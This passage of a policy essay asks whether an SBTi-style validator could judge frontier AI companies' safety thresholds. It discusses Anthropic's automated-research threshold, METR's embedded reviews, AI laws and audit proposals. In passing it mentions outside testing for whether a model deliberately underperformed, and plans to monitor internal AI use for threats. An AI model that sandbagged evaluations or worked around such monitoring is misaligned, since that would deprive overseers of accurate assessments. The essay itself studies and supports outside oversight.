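The companies also revise their texts far more often than the SBTi revises its standard. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In that period it twice revised its threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to mark the point where AI speeds up its own development. In April it clarified that the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

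Both changes have a sensible rationale, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". But the July change narrowed the definition just as the company was getting close to meeting it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed one when the model is obviously dangerous. Contrary to the first prediction, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the narrowed threshold.

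OpenAI's first decision about Astra shows how quickly a company can make such judgments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided the night before the 7 August announcement, based on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any other time, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like it. They receive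 the report almost unredacted, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

The company also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were right.

Most of the outside review so far has come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dealt with the risk that models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report. Its staff conceded at the time that their methods would not hold up if a company tried to game the review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and found the report's evidence generally clear.

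In May, METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and counted one missing answer as a "no", although each answer made up 6% of the total. METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. METR could only publish its criticism, whereas the SBTi's reviewers could have returned a submission like this one. METR did expect Anthropic to revise the report in response.

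Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the Risk Report itself when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked or cut their review, but did neither. The terms changed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, says the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

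### How close Anthropic was to a factor of two

Under one part of the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The company gives an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. (There is another way to meet the threshold, through models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. No model seems close to that.)

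Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator. In the ninefold example, that would give a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two.

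METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking they had not.

METR also made its own estimate of the pace in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with growth over roughly the previous nineteen months.

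| METR's calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would comfortably satisfy the second part of the test. The first part remained unresolved because the threshold of two is well inside the uncertainty interval. Few outside bodies will get better access than METR had, and even those would face the same difficulty as long as the threshold is a single number and the measurement is this uncertain.

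METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. SBTi Services also keeps a company's evidence confidential, but it gives a yes-or-no decision, whereas METR gave a range.

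Five days later Anthropic made the decision itself, stating in a 10 November filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

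It isn't clear whether METR influenced the decision. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but METR's staff had been inside the company for weeks by then. A decision based on forecasts has an advantage, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, but it is harder to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not share, and the filing doesn't give the expected size or date of the acceleration.

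The decision also exposes a gap in the rule on outside review, which applies when a *model* crosses the threshold. Anthropic has not said that any model has. Elsewhere in the policy, the company's plans for reaching the threshold include risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. Anthropic will probably commission such a review anyway, but its own scaling officer decides which passage governs.

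### Who pays METR, and what else it depends on

METR took no money from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment. It says it is funded by donations, and it has a public policy on conflicts of interest. AI companies do give it free use of their models, which it used in the Anthropic assessment mostly to analyze data. This arrangement creates less of a conflict of interest than charging fees to the companies under review.

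METR depends on AI companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies, acknowledges that METR needs strong working relationships with them and that this affected the design. For example, the companies had a "silent exit option". They also received a draft a week before publication, for notice but not approval. A company that can leave quietly has some of the protection that firms lost when the SBTi began labeling broken commitments in 2023, and readers can't tell which companies, if any, used the option.

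Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's model attacked in July. Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in it. But Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on its models, so it gains from Anthropic's success in a way that METR does not.

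### Government institutes and published ratings

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, are government-funded bodies that test AI models. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published comparisons with earlier models in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, but did not judge whether either company's thresholds had been crossed. Both institutes relied on the companies to provide the models voluntarily.

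The UK and US government AI institutes have an advantage over private evaluators in their access to classified knowledge about weapons and attacks. But a change of government can change what an institute works on. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

Nonprofits also grade the companies from public documents, without needing their permission. The French organization SaferAI rated their risk management in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. That summer the Future of Life Institute's panel of experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Both organizations ranked these three companies in the same order, which is mildly reassuring about the method, although they relied on much the same documents. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI development, so skeptics may discount its grades.

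Ratings like these are the only outside judgments of whether a whole framework is good enough. Like the scores ACT gives companies' climate plans, they are based on public data. They can't show whether a company applied its framework correctly to an unreleased model, because the evidence for that is private.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

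The code calls for more outside judgment than any other text in force. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to testing it internally. The company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company still chooses the evaluators, defines its own levels of risk and decides what remaining risk is acceptable. But it must send its framework and its reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies, and it can appoint experts to evaluate a model.

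California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that barely involved them would apparently still comply if it disclosed that. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the law increases obligation but adds almost no delegation. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, had also included yearly audits.

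New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents and creates a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it doesn't require an outside audit. Officials in the new office could learn enough to question a company's framework, but the company still sets its own thresholds.

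These laws have also led companies to write a second set of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the California and EU rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic handles the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. An outside reviewer would first have to decide which document to apply.

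None of the laws licenses a private body to judge AI companies. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill stalled in the state senate. Supporters now call such bodies independent verification organizations, and the nonprofit Fathom promotes them in other states. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes a similar system in which governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators that compete for companies' business.

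The lawsuit defense would give companies a reason to join without compelling them. But a developer that expects lawsuits would pay well for a lenient certifier, and the people harmed by its model would lose part of their claim. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the state's willingness to withdraw a license.

International promises are vaguer. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Since the call doesn't define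 "appropriate", each company can presumably still decide for itself when a test is needed.

### Proposals for reviewing frameworks from outside

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood and co-authors, is the most detailed proposal for using existing frameworks. An independent party would assess whether a company is complying with its own framework. The paper covers who could do this, what information they would see, how they would rate compliance, what they would publish, how the findings would affect the company's decisions, and when reviews would happen. It offers minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each question, so a company could start small.

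Homewood and co-authors expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure employees and outsiders. They acknowledge that reviews cost money, may leak secrets and can damage a company's reputation, and they look to other industries for remedies. The larger limitation is that a compliance reviewer has to accept the company's definitions. A reviewer of the Astra decision could have checked whether the advisory group met, saw the required evidence and insisted on the required safeguards, but could not have questioned OpenAI's definition of Critical, even if it was too loose. Anthropic's yearly procedural review is an existing check of this kind, but narrower.

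Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The institute works on standards and tries to persuade investors, insurers and customers to demand audits, but it doesn't plan to audit companies itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage co-wrote, proposes that auditors with secure access to non-public information verify companies' safety claims and evaluate their systems and practices against outside standards.

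The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. The first is close to the best outside testing when the paper was written, which was done with limited time and access. An audit at the highest level could detect deliberate deception by the company, and rival states might need that before they trusted each other's word. METR's staff described their 2025 methods as open to gaming, which puts them well short of that level. METR had far better access in its 2026 assessment at Anthropic, but it still worked with data that the company supplied.

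A label for the level of assurance would also correct customers' tendency to read "validated" as "audited", a problem the SBTi has struggled with. But there would still be no outside standard for what a threshold should be, and auditors can't evaluate practices against a standard until someone has written it.

None of these proposals appears to take the SBTi as its model. Homewood and co-authors and AVERI draw mainly on auditing and assurance in finance, security and other industries, and the verification bills use government licensing. Anthropic comes closest to describing the SBTi's approach. It writes that third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate, and that until then, standards organizations or auditors might review the arguments and enforce quality through voluntary mechanisms. Anthropic doesn't name a body that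 could do this, and for now its chief executive and scaling officer make the final decision.

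## Applying the same steps to an AI safety threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best one to try the SBTi's procedure on, because it contains a number and outsiders have already tried to measure it. Suppose the frontier developers set up a private validator modeled on the SBTi, and Anthropic submits this threshold to it.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, measured against two baselines. Progress must run at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. The validator would have to decide whether this definition is strict enough and then whether the company has crossed the threshold.

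### One definition for several companies

Unlike companies with climate targets, AI companies have no common minimum to meet, and their definitions of automated research differ widely. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the Critical level at a superhuman research-scientist agent, or at AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. Google DeepMind's framework gives no number and refers only to progress that accelerates substantially over historical rates. A company that had tripled its pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

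A validator could remove this difference without any theory of risk by choosing one definition and requiring every member to use one at least as strict. This part of the SBTi's practice would probably transfer most easily, since companies can agree on a definition without revealing secrets.

Deciding what the minimum should be is harder. The SBTi can trace its 42% to a carbon budget of 500 billion tonnes, though some steps rely on judgment. Anthropic's policy says its threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, but gives no reason for choosing 2 over 1.5 or 3.

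### Dividing a tolerable risk among developers

The nearest thing to a carbon budget for AI would be a total risk that society is willing to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold limits what a model can do. The paper found that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds at the time, although other industries do. Aviation regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark.

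The following calculation is purely illustrative. It borrows the nuclear figure only to have a starting number, and the rest is invented.

- Society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that frontier AI causes a catastrophe.
- Five developers share this equally, so each may impose a risk of 1 in 50,000.
- Each developer splits its share equally among the four dangers in Anthropic's policy (two kinds of weapons, misaligned models and automated research). That leaves 1 in 200,000 for automated research.
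- The risk from automated research is the chance that the developer's models have crossed the threshold, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe that year if they have.
- If the first chance is 50%, the second must be no more than 1 in 100,000.

Some of this resembles the climate method, including its disputes over fairness. If the validator required the same percentage cut in risk from every developer, it would favor the most reckless one, just as equal percentage cuts in emissions favor the bicycle maker that pollutes most. But if a sixth developer appeared, the others would have to reduce their shares of the risk to 1 in 60,000, whereas the SBTi has no way to make room for a start-up.

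The calculation breaks down at the last step. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe after crossing at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million. The first estimate is 100 times the developer's allowance, and the second is a tenth of it. Neither expert could prove the other wrong, because nobody has seen enough of these catastrophes or near misses to estimate how often they happen. By comparison, Larch's misread meters led it to overstate its emissions by 25%, and an engineer could have found the error in a day. Scientists can convert a temperature into tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they have no known way to convert a model's capabilities into a probability of disaster.

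The validator would also lack an agreed overall goal to start from. The SBTi took its temperature goals from those governments agreed on in Paris. No government has agreed on a tolerable level of AI risk, so a private validator would have to invent one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats regulators as the most legitimate people to choose that level.

The risks also do not simply add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Larch does the same damage whatever other companies emit. But if five models could each help someone make a weapon, and one developer perfected its safeguards, an attacker would use one of the other four. The calculation would show the risk falling by a fifth, when it might hardly fall. For weapons, holding every developer to the same full standard would make more sense than dividing an allowance among them.

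Adding up the danger from each company works better for automated research, because each company's internal models are a separate source of danger. But one company's actions still affect the others. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem when customers leave a clean producer for a dirty one.

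*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions because risk estimates are too unreliable. A validator could follow this by asking each company to state the risk it thinks its capability threshold implies and explain its reasoning. The validator could publish those estimates side by side and criticize them, but should not use them as a pass mark.

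### A trigger that allows for measurement error

If the criterion has to be a capability threshold, it needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Anthropic's policy has no rule for a case like METR's October estimate of 1.9, whose interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold. The table compares three possible rules, assuming the interval's bounds scale in proportion to the estimate.

| Rule | Main estimate at which the company must act | Result in October 2026 |
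|---|---|---|
| Act when the top of the interval reaches 2 | About 1.4 | Act |
| Act when the main estimate reaches 2 | 2.0 | Wait |
| Act when the bottom of the interval reaches 2 | About 2.5 | Wait |

The first rule seems best for a danger that could be irreversible. It also gives the company a reason to help evaluators measure well, since a narrower interval would let it go further before acting. Under the last rule, a company would benefit from keeping the measurement imprecise. The drawback of the first rule is false alarms. These would be expensive if the company had to stop work each time, so the required action might begin with stronger security and an outside review.

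The validator would also have to fix the baseline, which serves the same purpose as Larch's base year. According to Anthropic's list of updates, version 3.0 of its policy used a dated period and referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The policy now makes two comparisons, one of them with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe while AI is helping. METR's result varied so much with such choices of method that a company free to make them afterwards could get nearly any answer. Shein's choice of base year had a similar effect on its emissions target.

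Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger lighter safeguards. A validator could make these compulsory, for example by requiring a review whenever AI has written a given share of the company's research code without human changes. The share chosen would be as arbitrary as the SBTi's 40% trigger for scope 3, but two reviewers would be more likely to agree on whether the company had reached it.

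### Submission and review

Anthropic already produces something like a submission. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, each with its own section. Reviewers could turn each claim into a line on a checklist, much as SBTi Services breaks its criteria into indicators. (The report also has a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. A validator could not count that as an independent opinion.)

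A desk review would be enough to judge a threshold's definition, because the reviewer needs only the text and the reasoning behind it. It would not establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. For example, Brinsa reports that after METR saw Anthropic's private estimates of the speed-up, it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public report's "less than a factor of 2". A reviewer with only the public report would have had no reason to object to that wording.

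Access doesn't guarantee an answer either. METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Tests are also getting less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR staff in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), makes this point about public models. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements because its models score close to the maximum, as if Larch's gas meter stopped counting at 600 tonnes. The validator would have to keep replacing its tests, while the SBTi can keep using the same unit.

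*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work might have been slower. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Just as SBTi Services has a second reviewer examine each submission, an AI validator could have two teams estimate the speed-up from the same data and publish the difference between their estimates.

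METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every three months at five companies would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or only a dozen or so full-time reviewers. They would cover just one threshold, though, and few people have the necessary skills.

### Deadlines and labels

A threshold has no deadline, but some promises in Anthropic's policy do. Besides its regular risk reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, in certain categories, than those it has already analyzed publicly.

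The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed this deadline, because the version of the policy then in force required the company to publish an analysis of its Mythos model within 30 days. It adds that an early release to a small group of customers might have counted as a public deployment, which would have made the analysis due at once. Only Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to interpret the policy. A validator could rule on such a dispute quickly and record the result on a public register.

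The SBTi's label would therefore work well for these promises, as long as the deadline is counted from a date outsiders can establish. Under Anthropic's rule, the 30 days begin when the company makes a determination, so it can gain time by making the determination later. The validator could instead count from the day employees first use a model for research.

Even an honest company may notice a change late. Anthropic warned in the first version of its share-sale filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later added that this had already happened, Zinner reports. Reviews at fixed intervals are therefore safer than reviews that depend on the company noticing something. The SBTi waits for companies to apply, but an AI validator would need the right to begin a review itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power for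 risk reports, but had not used it when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared.

### Refusing a company that has competitors

When SBTi Services rejects a target, it does so privately and invites the company to try again. That would work for a badly worded AI safety threshold, but not for a finding that a model has crossed the threshold and lacks the promised safeguards, because the company could keep using the model while it revised its forms. The validator would have to publish that finding, or at least send it to a government, within days.

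An AI company that accepted the finding might still refuse to slow down alone. Semafor reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, one executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Larch may also lose sales to a less careful rival, but it can make large cuts to its emissions without stopping production.

A validator of AI safety thresholds could offer something that the SBTi does not. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it cannot meet a safety standard and has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A validator with access to every developer could supply that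 information by confirming to each that the others had met the standard. Anthropic's promise might then bind it in practice. The validator would have to share very little about each developer, to avoid helping competitors and to reduce the antitrust risk.

If the validator had no reliable method for judging a threshold, it should state publicly that it could not reach a decision, instead of turning companies away as the SBTi does with oil producers.

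### Payment and personal ties

With only five clients, the validator would need pooled payments made in advance. Social ties to the companies could also be a problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that by the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

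Anthropic's rules bar reviewers from being relatives, romantic partners or housemates of its employees, but not from being their friends or sharing an office with them. A stricter rule might exclude much of a small field. SBTi Services has less of this problem because a reviewer can check a bicycle maker's emissions inventory without belonging to the same social circles as its engineers. A validator of AI safety thresholds could publish each reviewer's ties to the company under review, bar reviewers from taking jobs there for a period afterward, and recruit some reviewers from universities and government laboratories.

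### Checking safeguards within months

The SBTi reviews progress after five years and may publish the result up to 18 months later. If the pace of AI progress doubled, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. That would be a 729-fold gain by Anthropic's yardstick of a ninefold gain in a normal year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so a validator would have to check every few months, and more often if progress sped up.

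A reviewer would check the safeguards that a company promised to have in place when it crossed the threshold. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from insiders. It also plans to make its own testers better at defeating the model's protections than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programs. A reviewer could check the first plan by sampling the logs and the second by comparing the flaws each group found. Anthropic's plan to do unconventional "moonshot" research on security is harder to check. Anthropic counted the launch of those projects as a goal achieved in April, then replaced it with more detailed goals.

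The company sets out more demanding measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand very capable attackers, but does not commit to following them on its own. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's framework never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, so a reviewer would have nothing to compare the company's conduct to. A validator should therefore approve a threshold only if the company attaches a list of safeguards that someone could inspect.

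Timing matters more for this threshold than for emissions because a failure could do more harm. The 1,125 extra tonnes from Larch's missed target are about one part in 36 million of a year's global emissions, and Larch could make up for them later. If a state stole a model that could automate AI research, the company could not undo the damage. Most missed AI deadlines would cause no harm, but nobody can tell in advance which one will. The check therefore has to come before the company relies on the model, and Anthropic's decision to count expected acceleration makes that possible.

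### Rewriting a threshold under pressure

Anthropic's weapons threshold shows why a validator would need rules about revising thresholds. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers to develop novel weapons. It now covers AI that can functionally substitute for the scarce human experts they would otherwise need. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more accurately, and the narrower version may be better, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have made the same change if no model had been close to the old one.

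A good rule would let a company revise a threshold at any time to correct mistakes, but require it to assess every model already in training or use under both the old and new wordings and publish both results. Readers could then see whether any model that crossed the old threshold no longer crosses the new one. The SBTi's practice of leaving old approvals valid when it changes its rules would not help here.

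The validator would also need a much faster way to revise its criteria than the SBTi's two-year process. A standing panel could issue a temporary interpretation within a week, publish its reasons, and leave changes to the full text for a yearly revision with public comment. Temporary interpretations would be the obvious target for lobbying, so each should lapse unless the yearly revision confirms it.

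### Legal force and rival validators

A validator's decisions could have some legal force even if no law named the validator. If a company copied the validator's definition into its published framework, California could already enforce it as the company's own promise. The company might then move the definition to another document. The contents of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal purposes, list risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. AI self-improvement has no tier of its own, although loss of control may cover part of it. A validator would have to insist that its definition appear in whichever document the law covers.

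If validators competed, they would start out specialized. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio and the US government's institute tested biological risks. The security firm Irregular and the US and UK institutes tested cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested whether the model deliberately underperformed. According to the same forum post, no outsider evaluated self-improvement. Because the companies choose their evaluators, they can leave a subject without an outside evaluator.

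Specialists probably know their own subjects better than a single large validator would. But with only one or two qualified bodies per subject, the random assignment that worked in Gujarat would make little difference. The validator could instead license the specialists, require an outside review of every threshold a company publishes, and occasionally have a second body repeat a review. A company could still favor a particular evaluator.

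### Supervisors with legal powers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges quotes the comparison but rejects it because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot send its supervisor home after an unwelcome report. The criticism about authority is stronger than the one about staffing, which money could solve.

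Nuclear and aviation regulators also have the advantage of legal powers. The US nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants and can order a reactor to shut down, and aviation regulators can ground an airliner. Engineers have studied failures in these systems for decades, so an AI inspector would know less even with legal powers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. In a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, METR (2026) drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. A private validator could narrow the gap with regulators by securing its access through a multi-year contract that requires public notice if the company ends it early.

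### The case for copying the SBTi

Supporters could begin with the gap between definitions based on a twofold and a fivefold speed-up. Two companies can adopt the same definition without a new law or access to confidential information, and until they do, the public cannot compare their decisions. Critics would probably object that five companies would agree on the loosest definition any of them could accept. The SBTi's record on this is mixed. It raised its minimum for scopes 1 and 2 to 1.5°C in 2022, after many companies had joined, but loosened the formula for recent base years in 2026. The risk would be smaller if the companies could advise on the definition but not vote on it.

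A public register would also be useful at little cost. It could show each threshold, every earlier wording, the date of the last outside review and any missed deadline. Walmart shared its SBTi label with more than 200 other companies, but a label on one of five AI developers would get wide news coverage, and its competitors would have reason to mention it. This is a guess, though, and a company confident of its lead might ignore the publicity.

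Peer pressure can strengthen or weaken safeguards. A developer that had paid for strict safeguards would want its rivals to do the same, and the validator would give it a respectable way to press them. But OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in response to a less careful competitor, so one defection could loosen several commitments.

The best argument for external validation of AI safety thresholds is probably that a validator could start now. Legislators have already built on the companies' own frameworks, and a tested criterion would give them a better one to copy. Skeptics would answer that it might also give legislators an excuse to wait, but California's legislators removed mandatory audits from their bill when no such validator existed, which suggests that legislators can delay without that excuse.

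### The case against

The main objection is that the validator would reassure people without checking what they care about. Suppose it approves Anthropic's definition of a threshold, and Anthropic later decides for itself that its newest model has not crossed it. Customers, investors and officials hear that the company has "validated safety thresholds" and assume that an outsider has examined the model. People can misread the climate badge in the same way, but a shopper who does so loses little, whereas a government that misread an AI validation might fail to intervene when it should.

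Gyges goes further and writes that the idea of embedding METR as a check looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems unfair to METR, which published its disagreements with Anthropic, and the article gives no evidence of Anthropic's intentions. But a voluntary scheme could weaken oversight even if everyone in it were sincere, because companies would point to it whenever a legislator proposed something stronger.

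To make its approval harder to misread, the validator could call it a "definition review", state beside it that nobody had assessed the models, and let it expire after six months. These steps may not be enough, because the SBTi publishes similar disclaimers and its badge is still easy to misread.

Another reply is that companies already reassure the public without outside review. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was accurate if its estimate was right, but it still gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to the threshold. Even a desk review by an outsider would be an improvement, as long as it did not delay something better. Whether it would cause a delay depends on politics, and can't be judged from the SBTi's history because governments had set climate policies long before the SBTi existed.

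The objection is strongest against a validator that judges only definitions. It is much weaker if the validator withholds approval until it has assessed at least one of the company's current models. That would make approval slower and more expensive to get, and one or two developers might not seek it. The register could list those developers as unassessed, which would be more informative than an approval of their wording.
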